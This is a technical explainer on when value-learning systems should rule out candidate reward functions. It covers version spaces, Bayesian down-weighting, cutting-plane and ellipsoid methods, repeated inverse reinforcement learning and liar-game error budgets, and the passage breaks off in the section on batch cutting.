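# When to rule out a candidate objective in value learning

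## Value hypotheses and what it means to rule one out

In value learning, an AI system works out what a person wants from evidence, instead of working towards a goal that a programmer wrote down in advance. The evidence can be answers to questions, choices between two options, or demonstrations of a task. The system does not know the person's objective at the start, so it holds a set of value hypotheses, each a possible account of what the person wants. Researchers usually write a value hypothesis as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or course of behaviour a number, higher for better ones.

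New evidence fits some value hypotheses and contradicts others. Many methods eliminate a contradicted hypothesis, so that it no longer affects what the system learns or does. This narrows the set of candidates, but it can also remove the right one, because people sometimes misread questions or press the wrong button.

### Why the system starts with several candidates

A single hand-written objective tends to leave out things that people care about. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a very capable system told to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. The system could follow that instruction while stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects and spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. Forbidding these one by one doesn't help much,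 since the system would move to the nearest route that nobody had thought to forbid. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video, where writing the rule by hand is close to hopeless but a system can learn it from labelled examples. Perhaps a system could learn values the same way.

Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes the most demanding form of this idea. The system learns an explicit utility function (here, a reward function) from human behaviour, and the function has to be good enough that maximizing it makes people better off than they could have made themselves. Several hypotheses have not been ruled out until the learning converges, and one of the practical dangers Shah lists is that the system may use the function to choose actions before then.

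Behaviour alone rarely shows which value hypothesis is right. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. Someone who already knows that Ben hates anchovies will suspect a mistake. Bayesian statistics represents that earlier knowledge in the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. The posterior is its probability after the evidence. A learner that lacks this knowledge and assumes people always pick what they want would immediately rule out "Ben wants tuna".

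### Version spaces

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) gives the standard account of learning by elimination, which predates concern about AI values. It describes a method for finding every rule that fits a set of positive and negative examples, and discusses the method's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The method works "without backtracking", so it never returns to a candidate it has dropped. When the data contain no errors, this saves work without any drawback.

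Mitchell's later textbook has a small example, in the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997). The learner has to work out on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast), which makes 96 possible days. A hypothesis is a list of requirements, such as "sunny, with strong wind", and there are 973 different ones. A hypothesis $h$ is consistent with the data $D$ if it gives the correct label $c(x)$ for every example $x$ so far. The version space is the set of all consistent hypotheses in the starting set $H$:

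$$VS_{H,D} = \{h \in H : h(x) = c(x) \text{ for every example } (x, c(x)) \text{ in } D\}$$

The simplest way to find the hypotheses that fit every example is to list all 973 and cross out each one that gets an example wrong. Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm finds the same set with less work by storing only the most specific and most general hypotheses that remain. When Aldo enjoys a day, the algorithm may have to replace the most specific hypotheses with more general ones. When he dislikes a day, it may have to replace the most general hypotheses with more specific ones. After four example days, six hypotheses remain. The most specific requires sun, warmth and strong wind. Of the two most general, one requires only sun and the other only warmth.

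The same construction also works for reward functions. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies how a system can pick a good response from several generated by a language model. Its reward functions give each response a 1 if it is acceptable and a 0 if it isn't, and its version space contains the reward functions that agree with every label in the training data.

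Mitchell's conditions for his algorithm are that the data contain no errors and that some hypothesis in the starting set describes the target correctly. The second condition is called realizability. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains that, in a Bayesian setting, this means the prior gives the truth at least some probability. In value learning, the person's true objective must therefore be among the candidates from the beginning.

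Including every conceivable hypothesis guarantees that the starting set contains the true objective, but then the learner can't generalize. With 96 possible days, there are $2^{96}$ possible sets of days that Aldo might enjoy, about $8 \times 10^{28}$. For every remaining hypothesis that includes a day the learner has not seen, there is another that differs only in excluding that day. A vote among the remaining hypotheses is therefore tied on every unseen day, however much data the learner has. A usable starting set has to leave out some hypotheses, and the true objective may be among them.

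Suppose the condition about errors fails, and someone records that Aldo disliked the second of his four days when he actually enjoyed it. The algorithm immediately removes the true hypothesis because it disagrees with the record. The first two days differ only in humidity, so the false record leaves only hypotheses that require normal humidity. In this case the problem soon shows, because Aldo enjoys the fourth day, which is humid, and the version space becomes empty. An empty version space is a useful warning, but it also occurs when the data are correct and the starting set lacks the true hypothesis.

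### Four hypotheses and two questions

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, described a small value learner with four hypotheses: cancer is good, cancer is bad, quality-adjusted life-years are good, and quality-adjusted life-years are bad. A quality-adjusted life-year is a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. The system asks its programmer two questions about what is good or better, and each hypothesis predicts a different pair of answers.

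| Value hypothesis | Is removing a tumour good? | Is killing everyone good? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer is good | No | No |
| Cancer is bad | Yes | Yes |
| Healthy life-years are good | Yes | No |
| Healthy life-years are bad | No | Yes |

The programmer answers yes to the tumour question. That removes "cancer is good" and "healthy life-years are bad". The programmer then answers no to the question about killing everyone, which removes "cancer is bad", since a world without people has no human cancer in it. Only "healthy life-years are good" is left. Each answer halved the set, the best that a yes-or-no question can guarantee, and with questions like these a learner needs only about $\log_2 n$ of them to search $n$ hypotheses. (Some sets offer no question that splits them evenly.)

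Taylor also warned that the procedure works very badly if the set lacks the hypothesis that people really want. If the set contains it and nobody accidentally falsifies it, the system will either find the right hypothesis or report that it is still uncertain.

The table shows the effect of accidental falsification. Suppose the programmer misreads the tumour question and answers no. This is a false answer, meaning one that contradicts the person's true objective, whatever the cause. It leaves "cancer is good" and "healthy life-years are bad". The programmer then truthfully answers no to the second question, which leaves only "cancer is good". No contradiction appears, because each of the four possible pairs of answers fits exactly one of the four hypotheses. Any mistaken answer therefore leads to a wrong conclusion. The dialogue is short because no question repeats information from another,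 but without that repetition it can't expose an error.

Another truthful answer, such as that curing leukaemia is good, would rule out the last candidate, and the empty set would signal a problem. But a learner that only asks questions to which the remaining candidates give different answers has no reason to ask this one, because only one candidate remains.

Leaving out the true objective can produce the same unnoticed failure. If the programmer wants healthy life-years but only with patients' consent, both truthful answers still support "healthy life-years are good". The system would then approve of treating people by force.

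Larger systems of this kind have the same weakness. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, in which a learner classifies a case only when all its remaining plausible hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a human. The paper's example is a classifier trained on pictures of Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. One hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank, and another is that the user cares about brightness. The two disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the system asks. If a wrong label had already removed the tank-type hypothesis, the system would not ask about that picture. Taylor and colleagues therefore promise eventual good behaviour only on the assumption that at least one good hypothesis stays plausible.

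### Deleting, down-weighting and ignoring

People use "ruling out" for three operations with quite different consequences. A system can delete a hypothesis, which is the only strict form of elimination, or it can keep the hypothesis and either give it a very small weight or ignore it when choosing an action.

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) show the difference between deleting a function and down-weighting it. Their algorithm predicts a sequence of yes-or-no labels by a weighted vote over a pool of functions, each starting with weight 1. When the vote is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every function that voted wrong by a fixed number $\beta$, where $0 \le \beta < 1$. With $\beta = 0$ this is the Halving Algorithm, which deletes a function at its first contradiction and, if no function fits all the data, eventually has none left to predict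 with. With $\beta$ above zero, they write, "No single inconsistency can eliminate a function."

Bayes' rule works in a similar way. The posterior of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior times the probability that it gives to the evidence:

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Deletion is the special case in which the learner assumes that answers are never false. A contradicted hypothesis then gives the evidence a probability of zero, so its posterior falls to zero and stays there. Suppose instead that Taylor's miniature learner starts with a prior of 25% on each hypothesis and assumes that each answer has an independent 5% chance of being false. After the mistaken no about the tumour and the truthful no about killing everyone, "cancer is good" has a posterior of about 90%, and the true hypothesis has just under 5%. Two more truthful answers to questions like the one about leukaemia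 exactly swap these figures. Under deletion, the first of those two answers would have left the learner with no hypotheses.

In practice, giving a hypothesis a low weight can amount to ruling it out. The active learners that Taylor and colleagues describe keep only the hypotheses that gave the data a sufficiently high probability, so which ones they delete depends a lot on where the designer sets the threshold.

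A system ignores a hypothesis when the hypothesis has no effect on how the system acts, whatever the system has learned. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on people's comparisons of responses, normally fits the one reward function that makes the recorded comparisons most likely and then trains the model to score well on it. Other reward functions may fit almost as well, but they don't affect what the model does, even though the data haven't refuted them.

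This can lead to bad responses even when every label is correct. Hanneke and colleagues construct a case with two possible responses to each prompt, A and B. Every candidate reward function accepts A, and every possible pattern of accepting or rejecting B across prompts matches some candidate, so no finite amount of data settles whether B is acceptable for a new prompt. A learner that picks one reward function consistent with the data may pick one that accepts B on every prompt it has not seen, and in the worst case it then gives a bad response to every new prompt. If the learner instead considers all the candidates, it always chooses A and needs no training data to do so.

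A system can restore an ignored hypothesis by consulting it again, and a down-weighted one by gathering enough evidence for it. But this corrects only the system's beliefs. If the system has done something irreversible in the meantime, the person is no better off than if it had deleted the right hypothesis.

### Why the two mistakes are unequal

A learner that eliminates hypotheses can err by keeping a wrong one or by deleting the right one.

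Keeping a wrong hypothesis means asking more questions, though often not many more. When each question can rule out half the candidates, doubling the number of candidates adds one question, and a million candidates take about twenty. Real questions may be much less efficient. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers have lost interest.

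Extra candidates also make a cautious system hesitate, and sometimes stop it from acting at all. In another construction by Hanneke and colleagues, at least one of two responses to a new prompt is always acceptable, but only the first is acceptable under some surviving reward functions and only the second under others. A rule that permits only responses acceptable under every surviving reward function therefore permits neither. Extra candidates also require more computation, because a method that weighs every candidate has to keep running all of them.

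These drawbacks can be serious, but a later truthful answer can still remove a wrong hypothesis that stays in the set. A method that only shrinks its set can't restore the right hypothesis after deleting it. If $V_t$ is the set after $t$ pieces of evidence, such a method guarantees that $V_{t+1}$ lies inside $V_t$, so a hypothesis missing from $V_t$ is missing from every later set. Better evidence can then only remove more of the wrong hypotheses that are left.

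After the correct hypothesis has been deleted, the best outcome is for the set of hypotheses to become empty, because somebody may then notice the error. The method cannot recover by itself, but a designer who still has the record of answers can start again from the full set and treat some of those answers as doubtful. If some hypotheses remain, they may come to agree with one another, and a system that asks for help only when they disagree will then stop asking.

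## How answers cut away reward functions when nobody errs

The learner with four hypotheses about cancer and healthy life-years could check them one at a time. Many value learners can't, because they consider rewards whose weights can take any value in a range, which makes infinitely many candidates. They can still work by elimination, because one answer rules out a whole region of weights. This method has strong guarantees, but they depend on every answer being true and on the person's real weights being among the candidates.

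### One comparison, one cut

Suppose a household robot scores each plan for cleaning a room on two features: how tidy the plan leaves the room and how quiet it is. Its reward for a plan is a weighted sum of the two scores:

$$r_w(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w \cdot x$$

Here $x$ lists the plan's scores and $w$ lists the weights. A value hypothesis is a choice of $w$, which is a point on a plane. Real systems use the same form with more features. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives each person six weights, for outcomes such as the life-years gained per donor heart and the distance hearts travel. For language models, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats a user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards and infers the weights from about ten answers.

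If the person truthfully prefers plan $x$ to plan $y$, the true weights satisfy $w \cdot x \ge w \cdot y$, which is the same as

$$w \cdot (x - y) \ge 0$$

With two weights, this inequality holds on one side of a straight line. With more weights, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side is a half-space. The learner keeps the half-space where the inequality holds and removes the other.

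Let each of the robot's weights lie between −1 and 1, so that the candidates fill a square of area 4. Let the true weights be 0.3 for tidiness and 0.8 for quiet. Two questions then have this effect:

| Question (tidiness, quiet) | Answer | Weights that survive | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.2) or B (0.3, 0.8)? | B | $w_2 \ge w_1$ | 2 |
| C (0.8, 0.6) or D (0.4, 0.4)? | C | $w_2 \ge -2w_1$ | 0.75 |

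The first cut removes the candidate (0.8, 0.3), for example. Under those weights A is worth 0.78 and B only 0.48, so the person should have chosen A. The second cut removes (−0.6, 0.7), under which the person dislikes tidy rooms. A triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1) survives, and the true weights are inside it. (A false answer would have put them outside it.)

Both lines pass through the origin, and so does the line for any other comparison of this kind. Such comparisons reveal only the ratio between the weights, because (0.3, 0.8) and (0.15, 0.4) rank every pair of plans in the same order.

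### Cutting through the middle

A cut through the middle of the surviving region removes a good share of it whichever way the person answers, while a cut near a corner can remove almost nothing. The centre-of-gravity method therefore makes each cut through the average of all the surviving points. Levin and Newman discovered this method independently in 1965.

Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) derives the method's guarantee from a 1960 lemma by Grünbaum. The lemma applies to convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Any half-space whose boundary passes through such a region's centre of gravity contains at least $1/e$ of the region's volume, or about 37%. Each central cut therefore leaves at most about 63% of the volume, however many dimensions there are. In the robot's triangle, the centre of gravity is at about (0.17, 0.67). The boundary for a question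 comparing plans (0.9, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.6) passes exactly through the centre of gravity, and the person's answer halves the area to 0.375.

With ten weights, this guarantees a millionfold reduction in volume after at most 31 cuts, but shrinking a ten-dimensional box only fourfold along each side reduces its volume by about as much. The volume reduction that corresponds to narrowing every side a thousandfold is guaranteed only after 151 cuts.

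The centre of gravity is hard to find. Bubeck writes that no efficient general procedure computes it exactly, though random sampling can approximate it. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) still describes the method as impractical in its basic form. The description of the region also grows with every cut, and Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) say in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that this makes methods that keep the exact region very slow over long runs.

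The ellipsoid method avoids the problem by replacing the exact region with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere whose centre the learner always knows. The learner cuts through that centre, keeps the half that agrees with the answer, and encloses this half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. An ellipsoid with centre $c$ consists of the points $w$ with $(w-c)^\top H^{-1}(w-c) \le 1$, where the matrix $H$ sets its shape. If the answer keeps the points with $(w-c)\cdot v \ge 0$, the new ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions is

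$$c' = c + \frac{1}{d+1}\,\frac{Hv}{\sqrt{v^\top H v}}, \qquad H' = \frac{d^2}{d^2-1}\left(H - \frac{2}{d+1}\,\frac{H v v^\top H}{v^\top H v}\right)$$

This is quick to calculate, but the volume falls slowly. The standard guarantee is that each new ellipsoid has at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the volume of the last. With ten weights this may mean a reduction of only 4.4% per cut, so a millionfold reduction can take 304 cuts instead of 31. (Bubeck proves a slightly sharper factor, which brings the figure down to 277.)

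Progress is slow because the new ellipsoid covers some of the candidates that the answer just ruled out. For the robot, the smallest circle around the starting square has a radius of about 1.41, and the first answer rules out half of it. The smallest ellipse around the other half has 77% of the circle's area and covers about 30% of the half that was ruled out. The weights (0.2, −0.2) are therefore back in the set, although a person with those weights would have chosen A.

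Successive ellipsoids aren't nested as version spaces are, so a refuted candidate can return. The ellipsoid method allows this to make computation easier, not to guard against hasty elimination. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) says the method's advantage over rivals that need far fewer cuts is its explicit formula for the enclosing ellipsoid. Which candidates return depends only on the geometry, not on whether the person answered confidently or guessed.

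### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A single task can't identify that function, because many reward functions explain the same demonstration, but new tasks can distinguish between them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) applies the ellipsoid method to an agent that works for the same person on one task after another.

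In this model, the person's reward has two parts: an intrinsic reward $\theta_\star$, which is fixed across tasks and unknown to the agent, and a task reward $R$, which the agent knows and which changes from task to task. For a self-driving car, $R$ might reward successful parallel parking, while $\theta_\star$ covers courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers. A car that maximized $R$ alone could park perfectly but box in other cars. In each task, the person wants the agent to maximize $\theta_\star + R$.

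Each policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) has a vector $x$ that gives the share of time the policy spends in each state of the world, with later times counting for less. The policy's value is then the weighted sum $(\theta_\star + R)\cdot x$, where $\theta_\star$ has $d$ entries, each between −1 and 1.

The protocol repeats four steps:

1. A task arrives. The agent has no say in which one, and the analysis even allows an adversary to pick it.
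2. The agent takes the centre $c$ of its current ellipsoid as its estimate of $\theta_\star$ and proposes the policy $x$ that is best under $c + R$.
3. The person compares this with their own best policy $x^\star$. If the loss $(\theta_\star + R)\cdot(x^\star - x)$ is no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person is satisfied and the agent learns nothing.
4. If the loss is greater than $\varepsilon$, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates $x^\star$. The agent cuts the ellipsoid through $c$, keeps the half where $(\theta - c)\cdot(x^\star - x) \ge 0$, and encloses that half in a new ellipsoid.

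Amin and colleagues prove that the agent makes at most $2d(d+1)\ln(4\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, which is $O(d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon))$, however many tasks it faces.

The proof starts from two facts about any mistake. The person loses more than $\varepsilon$, so $(\theta_\star + R)\cdot(x^\star - x) > \varepsilon$. The agent thought $x$ at least as good as $x^\star$, so $(c + R)\cdot(x^\star - x) \le 0$. Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward:

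$$(\theta_\star - c)\cdot(x^\star - x) > \varepsilon$$

The true reward is therefore strictly on the side that the agent keeps. A removed candidate $\theta$ has $(\theta - c)\cdot(x^\star - x) < 0$, so subtracting again gives $(\theta_\star - \theta)\cdot(x^\star - x) > \varepsilon$. The absolute values of the entries of $x^\star - x$ sum to at most 2, so $\theta$ must differ from $\theta_\star$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in at least one entry.

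No cut can remove a candidate closer to the truth than that, so a small box around $\theta_\star$ always survives. This box contains a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$, and the ellipsoid's volume can never fall below that ball's volume. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$, and each mistake shrinks the volume by at least the factor $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. Only a limited number of mistakes can therefore occur before the volume reaches its minimum.

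For ten weights and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 1,064 mistakes. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 raises the bound only to 1,571, because $\varepsilon$ appears inside a logarithm. Much of the bound's size comes from using ellipsoids. If the agent has enough compute to cut through the exact region's centre of gravity instead, the same argument gives at most 80 mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1.

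No algorithm can do much better than that in the worst case. Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound of $\Omega(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$ mistakes, meaning at least $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ up to a constant factor. They draw every intrinsic weight at random and let an adversary choose each task's reward so that the right decision depends only on whether one weight is above or below the middle of its remaining range. The agent can only guess, and each demonstration halves the range. One pass through all the weights produces $d/2$ mistakes on average, and the adversary can make about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ passes before the errors are too small to count.

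If the agent instead chooses the tasks and the person demonstrates each one straight away, $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$ demonstrations are enough, with no dependence on $d$. The agent sets up an artificial world where the person can either stay in each state or move to a reference state worth zero. If the person stays, the state's total reward is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. By adjusting the task reward between demonstrations, the agent runs a binary search on every state at once. Seven demonstrations locate each intrinsic reward to within 0.01. Each demonstration is a lot of work, though, because the person has to make a separate yes-or-no choice for every state.

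People can rarely show a complete policy, so in a more realistic version the person points out a bad action and then demonstrates what to do from that state onwards. A single run depends partly on chance, so the agent averages a batch of these demonstrations before each cut. The bound on mistakes then grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, extend the ellipsoid method to rewards that depend on context, such as a sepsis patient's age and weight. They find that the method needs the fewest samples when the expert supplies exact long-run averages, but loses this advantage when the expert supplies only sampled runs. It also can't train deep neural networks, which rules it out for most current systems.

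### When one mistake is too many

An agent that follows this protocol learns only by making mistakes. It acts as if the centre of its set were the truth and ignores every other surviving candidate, including any under which the action would be disastrous. At the start the centre is zero, so the agent maximizes only the task reward, as the car that boxes in its neighbours does.

The theorem limits how many mistakes the agent makes, but not when it makes them, and only the reward scale limits how bad each one can be. Killing a pedestrian counts as one mistake, and so does scratching a bumper. In the basic protocol, the agent only proposes a policy, so someone who can foresee its consequences can reject it before anything happens. In the version with sampled runs, the agent has already acted by the time someone demonstrates better driving, so the demonstration comes too late to prevent any harm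 from that run.

Adding up the losses takes their size into account. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) study a map service that recommends a route and then sees which route the driver takes. The driver's choice cuts the set of weights just as a demonstration does. They explain that the usual guarantees don't limit the total loss, because a method that has made one cut close to the true weights may still make later cuts far from them. Their own best bounds on the total loss grow either slowly with the number of rounds or exponentially with the number of weights.

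Two results remove both drawbacks. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient learner can keep its total loss below a fixed multiple of $d$, no matter how long it runs. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) lowers this bound to $13\sqrt{d}$ when the true weights and every option are vectors of length at most 1. AI systems found both proofs, and the Lean proof checker has verified the second.

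Neither method eliminates anything. The learner of Gupta and colleagues keeps one current estimate and a record of how much it has learned in each direction. Each correction moves the estimate, with shorter steps in directions where the learner has already learned a lot. If the estimate later drifts far from where it was when the learner made an entry in the record, the learner cancels that entry. Gupta and colleagues note that "no point is ruled out", and the true weights may lie anywhere. No method can improve on this total by more than a constant factor, so good performance on this measure doesn't require permanent elimination, even when nobody errs.

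A catastrophe is still possible. With ten weights the bound is about 40, and the loss in a single round can be as large as 2, so the bound allows twenty of the worst possible mistakes. An adversary can also offer pairs of options that each depend on one weight the learner knows nothing about, and any learner that has to choose then loses $\sqrt{d}$ in total on average. The learner can avoid this loss only by finding out what the person wants before acting.

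### Asking where the candidates disagree

If every surviving candidate predicts the same answer to a question, a truthful answer removes none of them. A learner that can choose its queries should therefore ask questions on which the candidates disagree, preferably ones that split them evenly. Geometrically, the boundary between candidates that predict different answers should run through the middle of the surviving region.

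Random questions become less useful as learning proceeds. After three answers, the robot's remaining weights all point within a 31-degree wedge. A boundary line at a random angle crosses that wedge only 17% of the time, so about five in six random questions rule out none of the remaining weights. Zilberstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with six weights. Random questions didn't reach the target accuracy within 250 attempts, while a method that cuts near the centre needed at most about 50.

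Twenty-six people then answered questions about heart transplants. For each question, they compared two sets of results for the whole US system, with figures such as deaths on the waiting list and life-years gained. The software first made up to 30 cuts near the centre of the region of surviving weights. This phase shrinks the region quickly but can stall, so a second phase, with a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions, completed the narrowing. Participants answered 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74.

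The outcomes in these questions were hypothetical, so the learner could ask about a policy that would kill hundreds of patients without anyone carrying it out. This is the main safety advantage of queries over learning from mistakes. The proofs assume exact agreement, but on ten further random questions, each person's learned weights predicted 76% of the answers exactly, or 91% with an allowance for near-ties.

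When tasks arrive from outside, a cautious agent could ask before every task on which any surviving candidates disagree. As long as nobody errs, it would never act against the person's wishes. But it may need many questions, because the boundary between two options may cross only a corner of the surviving region, and the answer may then remove only a small part of it. An agent that acts on the centre of the region avoids this problem because each of its mistakes leads to a cut through the centre. The bound on mistakes therefore doesn't limit the number of questions a cautious agent might ask.

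Some learners can't query anyone and must use existing comparisons. One is the Cutting Plane Preference Learner, from Simeone's (2025) master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *A Theory-Driven Approach to Large Language Models Alignment with Human Feedback*. It scores each chatbot response on properties such as length and style, turns each recorded preference into a half-space, and predicts further choices using the average of the weight vectors not ruled out.

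Simeone tested the predictions with two properties and eight hand-picked weight vectors. The same vectors generated the preferences, so the data had no errors. The learner predicted every test comparison correctly. Yet for a true vector of (1, 0.01), it chose (0.92, 0.38), which gives substantial weight to a property that hardly matters. The test happened to include no comparison on which these two vectors disagree. A learner can therefore predict recorded data perfectly and still have a sizeable error in its weights. A comparison chosen because the candidate vectors disagreed on it would have exposed the error.

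### Hypotheses that no question splits evenly

Good questions don't always exist. Jessica Taylor, who described the learner with four hypotheses, also gave a class of hypotheses for which this approach fails. The class contains one hypothesis $h$ and, for every possible question $q$, a hypothesis $h_q$ that agrees with $h$ on every question except $q$.

Suppose $h$ approves of any treatment that adds healthy life-years, and there are a million treatments to ask about. Each of the other million hypotheses agrees with $h$ except about one treatment, which is different for each hypothesis. Whichever treatment the learner asks about, all but one of the hypotheses predict the same answer. If $h$ is true, each answer removes only one rival, so the learner needs a million questions. Twenty would be enough if each answer removed half the remaining hypotheses. If one of the other hypotheses is true,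 the learner has to find its exception by chance, which takes about half a million questions on average. Asking only about treatments on which hypotheses disagree doesn't help, because one hypothesis disagrees with the rest about each treatment.

Such classes arise naturally when the set of hypotheses is very general. If it contains every computer program, as in idealized Solomonoff induction, it also contains every variant of those programs with one exception added. A learner could favour $h$ because it has a shorter description, but it would then be relying on $h$ when a million rivals had not been ruled out. Taylor wasn't sure that this would work.

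Weighted sums avoid the problem because they can't express an isolated exception. Changing a weight far enough to reverse one comparison reverses many similar ones too, so each answer gives information about questions nobody has asked. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without such structure, even finding the best outcome for two people can take an amount of information exponential in the number of features, if the learner knows only that neither person minds having more of a good thing. They chose weighted sums partly for this reason, but the choice limits what the learner can discover. No set of weights matches the preferences of someone who wants healthy life-years only with the patient's consent, unless a designer has made consent one of the features.

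## Allowing for false answers before making a cut

The guarantees for geometric cuts hold only if every answer is true, and people can easily give a false one when two options look alike. A learner can allow for this by eliminating a candidate only after it contradicts more than a small fixed number of answers. This keeps the true reward in the set as long as the person makes no more errors than that number, but the learner needs more questions to eliminate the wrong candidates.

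### How one false answer removes the true reward

Suppose the household robot's owner has true weights of 0.3 for tidiness and 0.8 for quiet, but presses the wrong button on the first question and picks plan A over the quieter plan B. The robot then removes every candidate with $w_2 > w_1$, including the true weights. The owner answers the second question correctly, but the remaining candidates, which cover an area of 1.25, are all on the wrong side of the first cut.

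Further truthful answers don't help. Each one keeps the remaining weights that are closest to the true direction, so those weights converge on the line $w_1 = w_2$, where tidiness and quiet count equally. But this person cares more than two and a half times as much about quiet as about tidiness. A question whose boundary ran between that line and the true weights could expose the error, but the remaining weights all predict the same answer to it, so the learner's selection rule gives no reason to choose it.

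In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that this happens with any kind of reward function, including neural networks. Their Lemma 5.1 covers a learner that takes answers in batches and keeps only the candidates that agree with all of them. If a batch contains even one false answer, the learner cuts the true reward, which by definition contradicts that answer. The true reward is then missing from every later set, because the learner never restores a candidate it has cut.

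The simplest protection against false answers is to repeat each question. Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, describe this for a learner trying to find an unknown number between 0 and 1. Suppose the number is 3/4 and the learner asks whether it is above 1/2. If the answer is false, the learner will search only the lower half from then on and never find the number. If the learner knows that at most $c$ answers will be false, it can ask each question $2c+1$ times and follow the majority. This triples the number of questions even for $c = 1$, and it fails if the person misreads the question in the same way each time.

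### Error budgets and Ulam's game

A learner can do much better by counting contradictions. It gives every hypothesis an error budget, the number of contradictions allowed before the learner eliminates it. If the person gives at most $c$ false answers in total, the true hypothesis is contradicted at most $c$ times, so the learner can safely eliminate any hypothesis that has been contradicted $c+1$ times.

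The learner with four hypotheses about cancer and healthy life-years can give each hypothesis a budget of one contradiction. The programmer mistakenly denies that removing a tumour is good, then truthfully denies that killing everyone is good. "Cancer is good" fits both answers, each of the life-years hypotheses contradicts one, and "cancer is bad" contradicts both, so the learner rules out only "cancer is bad". Under strict elimination, the same two answers left only "cancer is good".

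The mathematician Stanisław Ulam posed the standard version of this problem. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to a million, and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, one of which may be answered with a lie. Twenty questions are enough if every answer is true. Andrzej Pelc showed that one possible lie raises the number to 25, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

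A counting argument shows why 24 questions aren't enough. With $q$ questions, the player has $q+1$ ways to answer for each number, because they can tell the truth throughout or lie at any one of the $q$ questions. Each way produces a different string of answers, and no string may fit two numbers. There are only $2^q$ strings, so $n$ numbers require

$$n(q+1) \le 2^q$$

For a million numbers and 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side is about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the left side is 26 million and the right side is about 33.6 million.

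The strategy that needs only 25 questions begins as if nobody could lie. The questioner writes the numbers in binary and asks for each of the secret number's 20 digits. One number then fits all 20 answers, and 20 others contradict exactly one answer each. Every other number contradicts at least two answers and is ruled out, because at most one answer can be false. The next question asks whether the secret number is in a group containing the uncontradicted number and about half of the other 20. A yes gives every remaining number outside the group a second contradiction, which rules it out. A no rules out everything in the group except the uncontradicted number, which now has one contradiction like the other remaining numbers. In either case, four more questions are enough to identify the secret number.

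This takes far fewer questions than repetition. Asking each of the 20 questions twice, and a third time when the first two answers differ, can take 41. The error budget saves questions because each late question tests many earlier answers at once. By the same theory, the learner with four hypotheses needs five questions instead of two, provided it can find a question for every way of splitting the four.

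Further lies don't add much. Rivest, Meyer and colleagues, in *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*, allow up to $E$ false answers and sort the candidates by how many answers each one contradicts. They show that the worst case takes

$$\log_2 n + E\log_2\log_2 n + O(E\log_2 E)$$

questions, even when the questioner may ask only whether the number is below some value. In *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle*, Long (1992) later proved that their algorithm needs only $O(\log n + E)$ questions, so each extra lie costs at most a constant number. For a million numbers, the counting argument requires at least 29 questions with two lies and 33 with three.

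These results look encouraging for value learning, but they depend on two advantages that a value learner may lack. The questioner in Ulam's game can always find a question that splits the candidates well, and knows beforehand how many lies to expect. If the person answering lies more than expected, the questioner may eliminate the right number, just as a strict learner does after one lie.

### Voting on a batch of answers

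Xie and colleagues' method, Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting, gives neural-network reward functions an error budget. A value hypothesis $\theta$ is one setting of all the network's weights. The person compares pairs of short clips of a simulated robot moving, and the learner collects the answers in batches of $N$, usually ten.

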